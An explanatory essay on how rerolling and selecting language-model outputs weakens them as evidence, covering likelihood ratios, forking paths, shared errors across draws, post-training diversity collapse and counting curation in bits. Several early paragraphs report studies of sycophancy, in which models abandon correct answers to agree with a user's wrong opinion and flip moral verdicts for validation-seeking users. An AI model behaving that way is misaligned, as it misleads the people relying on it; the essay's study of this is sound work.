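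As with optional stopping, selection does no harm by itself when the reader can see everything. Senn (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian's conclusion about a quantity is the same whether the analyst chose that quantity before or after looking at the data, because the conclusion already uses all the data. If the sociologist published all seven of her draws, printing the last one in bold would not change what readers could conclude from them.

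Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning to dismiss any argument one dislikes on the grounds that someone selected it. After rerolling, the fact that a model produced the text is no longer evidence. But if the paragraph about the empty chair mentions a real survey of singers, the survey is still just as informative, and a reader can still judge an argument on its merits.

### What indifference leaves open

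The premise that the model is an indifferent sampler is true almost by construction, since a wish that appears nowhere in the prompt cannot affect the draws. (Some applications add stored notes about the user, and these count as part of the prompt.)

But indifference in this sense guarantees very little. The curator's hopes can still shape the prompt, and a sampler can be indifferent, as a pair of dice is, without its draws depending on the truth.

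Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much an opinion in the prompt changes a model's answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to follow the user's opinion at the expense of accuracy. They put some 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with no opinion attached, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate with correct opinions and least accurate with incorrect ones. After an incorrect opinion, the models abandoned about one in five of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

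The phrasing with the largest effect presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28. Crediting the wrong answer to an expert lowered it by 0.16, and an opinion that the user expressed with little confidence had the least influence. Seo and colleagues note that the "we" wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario. That makes it more relevant here, because a person who has a model continue her own notes is asking for such a continuation. Seo and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the view in the prompt changed the model's default answer without any rerolling.

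Judgments about people shift in the same way. In one case from *SyPS* (2026), someone asks whether they are wrong to want payment for emotional labor. A neutrally worded version of the question gets the verdict that they are wrong, and a version that seeks validation gets the opposite verdict on the same facts.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modeled a reasoner who states a hypothesis and asks such a source for more evidence. The source generates examples that fit the hypothesis instead of examples from the world, and the reasoner, unaware of this, updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose 100 people each consider one explanation 70% likely and its rival 30% likely, and that 70 of them name the first explanation and 30 name the rival. With enough examples, the 70 become nearly certain of the first explanation and the 30 nearly certain of the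 rival. The average belief in the first explanation is still 70%, so the group has learned nothing, even though each person has seen the evidence appear to build up. Their only error is to treat the source's examples as a sample of the world, and the model assumes no confirmation bias.

Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people, who tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants typed a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to present, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When it presented random even numbers from a list prepared in advance, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

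The prepared list is a useful kind of indifferent sampler because its sequences follow the true rule regardless of the participant's guess. The chatbot could see the guess, so its first reply was already biased toward confirming it, without any rerolling. The confidence figures warrant some caution because 16% of the people who got random sequences never gave a final rating. The task is also abstract, with nothing at stake. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring about the wider worry over sycophantic AI as a source of confirmation, and presents evidence that "should assuage such worries".

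### Agreement that does not depend on the truth

A likelihood ratio compares two probabilities, and a person who types in a view and gets agreement has evidence about only one of them. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) estimated both for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model. He presented 25 topics with one opinion and, in separate conversations, with the opposite opinion, and took 20 draws for each. The prompt asked the model to respond as a friend in a casual conversation and to begin with yes or no.

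On well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, about 96% of the draws agreed with the correct statement and fewer than 6% with the incorrect one, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of at least 16. On seven other topics, the draws agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average, so a "yes" has a ratio of about 1. Most of these topics were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs or tea versus coffee, but one was a common misconception about sugar.

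Looking at only one side can also make a stable preference look like flattery. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often with the claim that movies are better, so it had a stable leaning toward books. Anyone can check their own idea this way by opening a new conversation and typing in the opposite view.

The model's agreement is probably no evidence for the sociologist's idea. If nobody has studied why singers stay in amateur choirs, the training text contains what people like to write about choirs, and most of that would be the same whether her explanation is right or wrong. The model would then agree with the same probability, p, either way. The formula for a reported count becomes (p/p) × ((1 − p)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 for every n, so even an unselected first draw would have been no evidence.

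### Repeated draws and shared errors

Counting every draw instead of discarding some is a sensible response to these problems, but draws from one model are not independent evidence of what is true. If the sociologist takes ten draws from a neutral prompt and all ten agree with her, the assumptions at the start of this section give a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is far too high. The draws are independent samples of what the model generates, and the model was shaped by a single body of training text. If that text has made the model wrong on a question, all ten draws are likely to be wrong together.

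Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They split the error of each answer, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

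error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c is the additional error that all its draws share on that question, and u is the part peculiar to one draw. Averaging many draws shrinks u and leaves the rest untouched. For the typical model, the shared part accounted for a fraction ρ = 0.906 of the variance in errors across questions. The number of independent answers that N draws are worth is

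N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 30 draws this comes to 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error of a single answer by 1.7% in the typical model. If the draws had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

The sampling itself worked as it should, since the draws were almost perfectly uncorrelated once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the shared error. The models were mostly small, and none had more than 72 billion parameters. But the same pattern appears when a model grades answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings, and that going from ten ratings to twenty added almost nothing.

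The choir example therefore needs correcting. Suppose that 90% of the model's draws agree with the sociologist if it leans toward her view, and 10% do if it leans away. Let the chance that it leans toward her view be 62.5% if the view is true and 25% if it is false. A single draw then still agrees with her 60% of the time if the view is true (0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it is false, but the probabilities for multiple draws change.

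| What the reader learns | Ratio if draws are independent | Ratio if draws share a lean |
|---|---|---|
| One unselected draw agreed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten unselected draws all agreed | 1,024 | 2.5 |
| The third draw was the first to agree | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| The fifth draw was the first to agree | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| A draw agreed within a limit of five | 1.19 | 1.40 |
| The curator rerolled until a draw agreed, count unknown | 1 | 1 |

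Repeated draws show which way the model leans, but the lean is only modest evidence. Leaning toward the view has a ratio of 0.625/0.25, or 2.5, and leaning away has a ratio of 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. The ratio stays within that range however many draws the reader sees, which limits how much a long search can count against the view and how much unanimous agreement can count for it. The bottom row is the same in both columns because a curator who never gives up finds an agreeing draw whichever way the model leans.

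Asking a different model helps somewhat. In the Fermi data, the errors of draws from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, one draw from each of 30 models would be worth about 1.65 independent draws. Panels of models acting as judges do a little better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the maximum for its models at about 2.6 independent votes, however large the panel, and in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) a unanimous verdict from ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent votes. For reasoning problems with a definite answer, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models identified the correct solution from a set of twelve more reliably than agreement among repeated answers from one model, because different models share fewer mistakes.

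### How much variety there is to choose from

A curator can only select among draws that differ, and post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, makes draws more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took 16 draws per prompt from the open model Olmo 3 at each stage of its training. The base model's 16 draws contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings on average, and the finished assistants' draws about 1.8. By a second measure, how far apart the draws are in meaning, the two finished versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. On a set of questions about contested values, the version trained to reason before answering kept 22%.

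On story prompts, the range of wording in the reasoning version's draws rose while the range of meaning fell by more than half. Someone who rerolls an assistant may therefore read ten paragraphs that express the same idea in different words, and could easily mistake them for ten opinions. Using a larger assistant doesn't solve this, since in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger assistants mostly produced less varied stories than smaller ones from the same family.

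The concentration is easy to count in very short answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and, separately, to pick any word at all, normally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the models could pick any word. In the 20 categories where Parikh could compare the models with American students, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average, compared with 36% of the students' first responses.

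There is more disagreement about how similar longer answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported heavy repetition within and between more than 70 models on open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined that evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the first paper's main similarity threshold just because they answered the same prompt. They don't dispute that answers cluster, and in their own sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The sample also had a long tail of rarer comparisons, including a glacier (2.9%), a tide (2.5%) and a candle (2.3%), although much of it came from a few models that tended to offer several metaphors at once.

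The rarer a view is, the more draws a curator needs, on average, to find it. If the view appears in a fraction p of draws, the chance of seeing it at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and it takes an average of 1/p draws to see it for the first time.

| Share of draws that state the view | Chance of seeing it within 20 draws | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 100% | 4 |
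| 10% | 88% | 22 |
| 2% | 33% | 114 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,302 |

Post-training can greatly increase the number of tries needed to get a particular answer. In Parikh's comparison, 14% of the students asked for a fruit said "orange" first, so someone questioning students at random would hear it about once every seven answers. The models gave "orange" 3 times in 828 answers, or once every 276 on average.

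Raising the temperature adds less useful variety than one might hope. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The paper examines the probabilities that models assign to each possible next token, and finds that a few acceptable tokens get nearly all the probability, while the remaining acceptable ones are scattered among many unacceptable ones. A higher temperature spreads probability over both kinds, so much of the extra variety is nonsense. The temperature setting may also have no effect. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models still varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

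Rerolling weakens the evidence from a kept text less when the model's draws vary little and the curator has limited patience. In the table of shared leans, a model whose draws went 90% one way gave a ratio of 1.40 when the curator stopped after at most five tries. If the draws go 99% one way, and a single draw still has a ratio of 2, the same five tries give a ratio of 1.88. Rerolling hardly matters in that case because the curator either gets agreement on the first try or almost certainly doesn't get it within five.

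The protection lasts only as long as she leaves the prompt unchanged. A curator who has read twenty similar paragraphs about the pleasure of singing is unlikely to read another hundred in the hope that one mentions an empty chair. She can mention the empty chair in the prompt instead. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increases variety, so a general request for less obvious explanations might be enough. If she states her own explanation and asks whether it sounds right, she may get agreement on the first draw.

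## The garden of forking paths and the draft accepted first time

So far the sociologist has weakened her evidence by throwing draws away. Suppose instead that she keeps the model's first draw, the paragraph about the empty chair, but would have rerolled it if it had described a choir where nobody notices who is missing. Whether that weakens her evidence depends on which theory of evidence one accepts, and statisticians have disagreed about this for decades.

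### One test that could have been another

Gelman and Loken (2013) describe the statistical version of her case in *The garden of forking paths* and compare four procedures. In their notation, y is the data, T is the test, and φ stands for the choices that go into the test, such as which participants to leave out and which groups to compare.

1. T(y): the researcher runs a single fixed test.
2. T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the researcher chooses one before seeing the data.
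3. T(y; φ(y)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different.
4. T(y; φ_best(y)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best result, which Gelman and Loken call fishing.

Gelman and Loken think that many researchers run only one test but choose it based on the data. When critics point this out, the researchers think they are being accused of fishing and reply that they ran only one test. That is usually true, but it doesn't show that they would have run the same test on other data.

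Their example is an imaginary study of party identification and mathematics. A researcher expects Democrats to do better on a short test when the problems are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. Finding this pattern only among men would fit the hypothesis, because men may be more ideological, but so would finding it only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The pattern might also appear only among men whose interviewer was a woman. The participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale of party identification, so the researcher also has to decide who counts as a Democrat and what to do with independents. Each decision can look obvious once the data are in, which is why Gelman and Loken write that "whatever route you take seems predetermined".

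A researcher can have an inflated false positive rate even if she runs only one test. Suppose there is no effect, and she looks at a graph, sees a stronger pattern among men, and tests only the men. If she would have tested only the women had their pattern been stronger, her false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, instead of 5%. A p-value describes what would happen across all the datasets she might have collected, so it depends on which group she would have tested in the others.

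In 2016 the American Statistical Association warned that readers cannot interpret a p-value without knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) replied that knowing this number is not enough, because the problem includes "multiple potential comparisons".

### The same procedures with a language model

Each procedure corresponds to a way of working with a language model.

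| Procedure | With a language model |
|---|---|
| A single fixed test | The curator uses one standard prompt for every question, takes one draw and applies a standard rule for what counts as agreement |
| A test chosen in advance | The curator writes a prompt for this question and notes, before generating anything, how many draws to take and what would count as agreement |
| One test that depends on the data | The curator keeps the only draw, but would have rerolled it, changed the prompt or interpreted it differently if it had come out otherwise |
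| Many tests with the best reported | The curator takes seven draws and shows the one that agrees |

The garden of forking paths is an imperfect match for rerolling because Gelman and Loken's researcher has one dataset and a choice of analyses, while a reroll replaces the data. A curator makes both kinds of choice when she decides whether to keep a draw and what it means for her idea. The best defense of accepting a first draft covers only the decision to keep it.

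### The case against the first draft

Suppose, as before, that a draw agrees with the sociologist's view 60% of the time if the view is true and 30% if it is false. If her view is false, committing to a single draw would give her an agreeing text 30% of the time. Being willing to take up to five draws would raise that to 83%, and being willing to continue until one agreed would raise it to 100%.

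These rates describe her whole procedure, including the times when the first draw happens to please her. On this argument, a first draw that agrees with her is no evidence at all, because she was going to end up with an agreeing text whether her view was true or false. Gelman makes this argument in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, where he imagines a researcher who denies p-hacking because he ran only one comparison. Gelman replies that the problem of multiple potential comparisons remains as long as the data influenced the choice of analysis.

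The obvious objection is that she made one draw and discarded nothing. Suppose a colleague who had promised to keep whatever came out types the same prompt and happens to get the same paragraph, word for word. The two differ only in what they would have done with a paragraph that neither of them received. It seems odd that the text should be evidence for one and not for the other.

In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) retell a story by the statistician John Pratt that makes the same objection. An experimenter takes 25 measurements, all between 72 and 99, and a statistician analyzes them. The statistician then learns that the instrument reads only up to 100. The experimenter reassures him that after a reading of 100 he would have switched to an instrument with a higher range. The next day, the experimenter discovers that the second instrument was broken, and admits that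 he would not have waited for a repair. The statistician now wants a different analysis, because the first instrument would have recorded any value above 100 as 100. The experimenter is outraged, because every reading was below 100 and so he got exactly the data he would have got with both instruments working.

Similarly, suppose the sociologist accepts the first draft and then learns that she had reached her daily message limit and could not have rerolled. Judged by error rates, her procedure had a false positive rate of 30% rather than 100%, so the paragraph is evidence after all, because of a limit she didn't know about and never ran into.

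This is a good reason to doubt that error rates measure the evidence in a particular text, but they still measure how often a way of working misleads people. If 100 curators with false views each reroll until a draw agrees with them, all 100 will end up with an agreeing text, about 30 of them on the first draw. A reader who sees only those texts has good reason to care about the 100% error rate.

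### What the likelihoods leave out

Berger and Wolpert side with the experimenter. They defend the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity lies in how probable the actual data are under each possible value of that quantity. Data that never turned up have no influence. (They admit that they are not impartial, since the book's purpose is to promote the principle.)

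The sociologist's record is "the first draw agreed, and I stopped". As with her choir interviews, the stopping rule cancels out, so the likelihood ratio is 2, the same as her colleague's. Her plan to reroll a draw that disagreed affects only the probabilities of other records, such as "the first draw disagreed, and the second agreed". On this theory, an accepted first draft is exactly as strong evidence as a draw from someone who would have kept any result.

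The calculation assumes the reader knows there was only one draw. Berger and Wolpert accept that readers have to account for data that someone left out, as when a trade journal prints only "significant" experiments. For the same text, the ratio is 2 for the sociologist but still 1 for a reader who knows only that she rerolls until she is satisfied.

She can close this gap by reporting that it was her first draw, if the reader believes her. Suppose that every curator rerolls until a draw agrees with the view, and that a quarter of those who needed more than one draw also describe the result as their first, perhaps because they forgot the others. A reader then sees this description with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 if the view is true and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.47. A curator can easily make this mistake honestly, since she may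 not count draws from an earlier wording of the prompt or one she abandoned after a sentence.

### Deciding afterwards what the text confirms

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that everyone can tell whether a draw agrees. The sociologist's original hunch, that people stay in amateur choirs because somebody notices when they are missing, is fairly specific. If her notes contained only the vaguer thought that being noticed is what matters in a choir, the model might generate either of these two paragraphs.

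In one, an alto stays away for a month. Somebody from her section phones every week, nobody takes her chair, and in the spring she comes back. The sociologist would take this as support, because the alto returned to people who had noticed she was gone.

In the other, a bass misses a month of rehearsals and nobody mentions it. He comes back anyway and sings there for another ten years. The sociologist could welcome this too, reasoning that the bass keeps coming because he still hopes somebody will notice him.

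The two interpretations make opposite predictions. If the alto is typical, members whose absence gets noticed should stay longer. If the bass is typical, members whose absence goes unnoticed should stay longer. Suppose the model generates the paragraphs with these probabilities:

| If this is true | Alto paragraph | Bass paragraph | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay when others notice their absence | 60% | 20% | 20% |
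| People stay when nobody notices, hoping that somebody will | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Being noticed makes no difference | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If she had committed in advance to the version in the top row, the alto paragraph would have a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, relative to the possibility that being noticed makes no difference. The bass paragraph would have a ratio of 0.5 and count against her.

If she has not chosen a version and finds both equally plausible, the alto paragraph has an average probability of 40% under her hunch. It would have the same probability if being noticed made no difference, so the ratio is 1. The paragraph makes one version of the hunch more plausible and the other less, but the hunch as a whole is only as plausible as it was before. The same is true of the bass paragraph.

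She probably won't do this calculation in practice. If she gets the alto paragraph, she will remember her hunch as the version in the top row, and if she gets the bass paragraph, she will remember it as the other version. Either way, she will credit the version she remembers with a ratio of 1.5. Even if being noticed makes no difference, 80% of first draws will seem to support her, compared with 40% if she had picked one version beforehand. Her apparent support is therefore worthless when judged by likelihoods and unreliable when judged by error rates, even though she took one draw, kept it and would have reported it honestly.

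A likelihood ratio does not by itself protect against a hypothesis fitted to the data. Any particular sequence of ten flips of a fair coin has a probability of 1/1,024. If the coin was bound to land in that sequence, the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio favors this absurd hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. A Bayesian avoids this conclusion by giving each of the 1,024 such hypotheses, one per sequence, only a tiny prior probability. The sociologist would likewise have to divide her prior probability among all the things her hunch could have meant, which is hard to do fairly once she has read the paragraph.

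Generating more text can make this worse. Gelman (2017) complains that Daryl Bem supported his work on extrasensory perception with "conceptual replications", open-ended studies that researchers can interpret as successes. Suppose the sociologist gets the alto paragraph on Monday and the bass paragraph on Tuesday, and counts both as confirmations. If the draws are independent evidence, the combined ratio for either version is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so both versions have become less likely relative to the possibility that being noticed makes no difference.

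Gelman and Loken found the same flexibility in published psychology. Bem reported that students could anticipate the position of erotic pictures better than chance, and he insisted that he had specified this hypothesis in advance. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but they point out that significantly worse performance would also have fitted his theory, since arousal could have interfered with the students' powers.

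Another of their cases is a study by Beall and Tracy, which found that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. A result for only red or only pink would also have fitted the theory. A result for white and gray might have fitted too, because bland colors make a pink face stand out. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and that treating days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile was standard practice. But a similar study in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14, and compared them only with days 17 to 25. According to *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), a later count found 168 combinations of options in one such literature.

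These criticisms concern what people would have done, which is hard to prove, and Gelman and Loken concede that the criticisms may seem unfair. Their best evidence is that similar studies made different choices and that nobody had published a plan in advance. A curator can't judge any better what she herself would have done. The sociologist may sincerely believe that she would have accepted the bass paragraph as a point against her, but how she treated unwelcome draws in other sessions is probably better evidence.

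She could also admit that a different paragraph would have led her to a different idea, and say that this is why she uses the model. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for researchers who say the same about their data, since a paper should report what researchers found and not only what they expected. But those researchers can no longer use the p-value as an argument. Similarly, the paragraph may have given the sociologist a good idea about choirs, but she can't also present the paragraph as a test that the idea passed.

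### Rubin's four remedies

Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, distinguishes two kinds of rule for choosing an analysis. A result-neutral rule, such as transforming the scores if their distribution is badly skewed, depends on the data but not on whether the result is welcome. Under a result-biased rule, the researcher keeps trying analyses until one gives a significant result, as in p-hacking.

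Rubin thinks even result-neutral rules are a serious problem. Three yes-or-no decisions about a dataset create eight possible tests, and he calculates that this raises the false positive rate from 5% to 33.66%. That figure is 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests is significant. But the researcher runs only one of the eight on any given sample. If the choice of test is unrelated to whether it comes out significant, the overall rate is an average of eight rates of 5%, which is still 5%. The rate would reach 33.66% only if the researcher ended up running a significant test whenever one of the eight was significant, which a result-neutral rule would not ensure.

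The distinction is useful for rerolling because people discard draws for many reasons. Suppose the sociologist rerolls only when a paragraph breaks off mid-sentence, and that agreeing and disagreeing paragraphs break off equally often. Her kept text still agrees 60% of the time if her view is true and 30% if it is false, so its ratio is still 2, however many fragments she threw away. A neutral-sounding rule such as "reroll if it is badly written" is biased if she thinks the paragraphs that agree with her are better written.

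Rubin's first remedy is a stricter significance threshold. In a summary of the paper, he suggests halving it for one fork and quartering it for two. He thinks this works for result-neutral rules, where one can count the possible tests, but is impossible for p-hacking, where nobody knows how many tests the researcher would have tried. A curator who rerolls until she is satisfied has the same problem, because she doesn't know how many draws to correct for.

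He finds that preregistration, which means recording the plan before collecting the data, works against p-hacking but not against result-neutral forks. A plan with rules like "if the scores are skewed, transform them" still contains the forks, and a plan without such rules may leave the researcher stuck with a poor analysis. The summary simply calls preregistration ineffective. For a curator this is a weak objection, because neutral forks do little harm and the plan can be very short. The sociologist needs to write down the prompt, the number of draws, and what would count for and against her idea. If she had written "members whose absence gets noticed stay longer", she could not have welcomed the bass paragraph.

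Rubin also discusses a version of preregistration that hides information from researchers. For instance, they decide how to treat outliers without knowing which variable is which. Similarly, the sociologist could ask a colleague who has never heard her idea to decide which draws are written well enough to keep. Rubin says this blinding prevents p-hacking and leaves only the result-neutral forks.

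The third remedy, sensitivity analysis, means also running the analyses that one would have run at each fork and reporting how the results change. Rubin's verdict is much the same as for preregistration. Sensitivity analysis can expose p-hacking, but it doesn't change the significance threshold, includes some tests that don't suit the data, and shows only how results vary within one sample. A curator can do something similar by taking ten more draws and showing all of them.

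Rubin's last option is to give up the Neyman-Pearson approach, which judges a test by how often it would mislead over many repetitions. He mentions two replacements, a Bayesian approach and one that follows the statistician Ronald Fisher in treating a p-value as a graded measure of evidence from the sample at hand. Rubin argues that neither has the forking paths problem, because neither depends on tests that the researcher might have run on other samples.

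This answers one objection to accepting the first draft, for the reason Berger and Wolpert give, but it doesn't help with a vague hunch. Gelman and Loken warn that a Bayesian analysis must use all the data, not just the comparison that stands out, and Gelman includes Bayes factors among the methods that people can misuse, even inadvertently, to make evidence look strong.

Gelman and Loken think researchers should be free to learn from their data, and say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend exploring first and then repeating the study with a fixed plan. They cite a team led by Brian Nosek that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, the team repeated the study with a new sample and a fixed analysis. The team estimated that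 the second study had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

The sociologist can do the same with her first draft. She can write down the prediction from the alto paragraph that singers who get a phone call after an absence are more likely to return the next season, and then test it by asking some singers.

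## Measuring how much the curator chose

A reader learns very little from a note such as "lightly curated". The curator may have kept one draw out of two or one out of two hundred, and may have chosen once or at every paragraph. Some people who write with Loom instead report bits of selection, which is roughly the number of times the curator cut the options in half.

### Counting in bits

One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Keeping one paragraph out of four takes two bits, because the curator could first choose a pair and then choose within the pair. In general, keeping one of n takes log₂ n bits. The bits from each choice add up, so a text of ten paragraphs, each chosen from four, takes 20 bits.

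A reader explained this method in the comments on Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a 2022 blog post about Janus's experiments, and said that Janus usually reports the total. Another reader had asked for such a figure for a Harry Potter fan fiction continuation, linked in the post, that GPT-3 had written under Janus's curation. This second reader wrote, "I can't tell how impressed to be" without knowing how many branches Janus had considered, and compared the missing figure to the correction that scientific studies should make when they test many things at once.

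The curator usually contributes fewer bits per choice as a text grows. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 guide to cyborgism, describes generating five to ten continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than three a few levels in. An early choice therefore contributes 2.3 to 3.3 bits, and a later one at most one bit.

The number of bits of selection limits how much more common a curator can make any feature of the text by choosing. Suppose one draw in a thousand mentions an empty chair. If the sociologist picks from four draws, which is two bits of selection, her kept text can mention an empty chair only if at least one of the four does, and the chance of that is at most four in a thousand. Two bits can therefore make any feature at most four times as common. With twenty bits the limit is about a million times, which rules out very little.

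The count can also be much too high. If the sociologist picked one of the four by rolling a die, the count would still be two bits, but the text she kept would be an ordinary draw.

A LessWrong commenter suggested a procedure that avoids this. The curator divides everything the model might write next into two equally likely halves. She then either picks a half, which counts as one bit of choice, or flips a coin, which counts as zero. In practice, the commenter suggested, she could generate three paragraphs and then keep one or go back a step. Each round counts as two bits because she has four options, even if she likes none of the paragraphs and goes back.

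### KL divergence

The commenter meant this as a way to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It measures how far the texts that a curator keeps differ from the texts that the model would write without her. (It isn't a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two sides changes the result.) For each text she might keep, divide its probability as a kept text by its probability as an ordinary draw, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average over the texts she keeps:

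D = average of log₂ (probability as a kept text / probability as a draw)

With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. With natural logarithms it is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the sociologist rerolls until she gets an acceptable paragraph, and that only one draw in four is acceptable. She discards the other three quarters, so each acceptable paragraph is four times as probable among her kept texts as among the model's draws. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the shift is exactly two bits. If a fraction w of draws is acceptable, the shift is log₂(1/w) bits.

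Under the commenter's procedure, the same search would use more bits. A round of three paragraphs includes at least one acceptable paragraph 58% of the time, so she needs 1.73 rounds on average and uses about 3.5 bits. The bit count is an upper bound on the shift, which can be much smaller.

Now suppose she generates exactly four draws and keeps the best. This shifts the text by less than one bit. AI developers use the same method with an automatic score in place of a person's taste, and call it best-of-n sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it shifts the distribution by at most

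ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats, which is 0.92 bits.

The formula comes from ranking all possible draws from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of four falls below rank u only if all four draws do, which has probability u⁴. A draw at rank u is therefore 4u³ times as common among the kept texts as among ordinary draws. That makes the very best draws four times as common and median draws half as common. Averaging the logarithm of 4u³ over the kept texts gives 0.64 nats.

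Picking the best of four draws and rerolling until one lands in the top quarter both take four draws on average. But 32% of batches of four (0.75⁴) contain no top-quarter draw, and the curator who picks the best of four then keeps a lesser one. The curator who rerolls always keeps a top-quarter draw, so her texts differ more from the model's usual output.

| Draws to choose from (n) | Loom-style count, or rerolling until a one-in-n event | Keeping the best of n, at most |
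|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 101 | 6.7 bits | 5.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.5 bits |

Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, can be far too high when a model has few likely outputs. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the curator prefers. However many draws she takes, she can at most get the preferred output every time, which is a shift of one bit. At n = 101 the formula gives 5.2 bits. They found a similar gap when they asked a small Google model for the capital of France. For whole paragraphs, which almost never come out the same twice, the formula is close to exact.

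A curator rarely knows what share of draws would pass her acceptance rule, but she can estimate it from the number of draws she needed. If draw M was the first to pass, Beirami and colleagues estimate the shift in nats as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M − 1). The sociologist stopped at her seventh draw, so the estimate is 2.45 nats, or 3.5 bits. If one draw in ten states her idea, as assumed earlier, the true figure is 3.3 bits.

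That agreement is partly luck. The estimate is right on average, but a single search can be far off. If her first draw had stated the idea, the estimate would have been zero, even though her rule would have been just as strict. The estimate also assumes that her rule stays fixed while she searches, but a tired curator probably lowers her standards.

The total should also include words the curator types herself, because typing a phrase has the same effect as rerolling until the model generates it. If the model would have written "an empty chair" at that point once in a thousand draws, the sociologist adds about ten bits by typing those three words. According to *Cyborgism*, Janus's own insertions are often half a sentence or a single word. The Astral Codex Ten reader who explained the method was unsure whether Janus's figures include typed words.

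Some software now displays the probabilities needed for this calculation. *First Cloth* (2026) records the first text that a person and two models wrote with coloom, a new branching tool. It gives a log-probability of −1.88, or about a 15% chance, for the base model's most likely continuation, "working". A person who typed that continuation instead of sampling it would add 1.88 nats, or 2.7 bits.

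### How small choices add up

Choosing one paragraph out of four is a mild intervention for a single paragraph, but its effect compounds over a longer text. Suppose half of all paragraphs lean toward the sociologist's view and half lean away. If she generates ten in a row and keeps each one, all ten will lean toward her view in about one text in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). If she can choose from four draws at each step, at least one will lean toward her view 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so she can get ten in a row in 52% of texts (0.9375¹⁰).

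| Draws to choose from at each step | Chance that all ten passages can lean her way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 8 | 96% |

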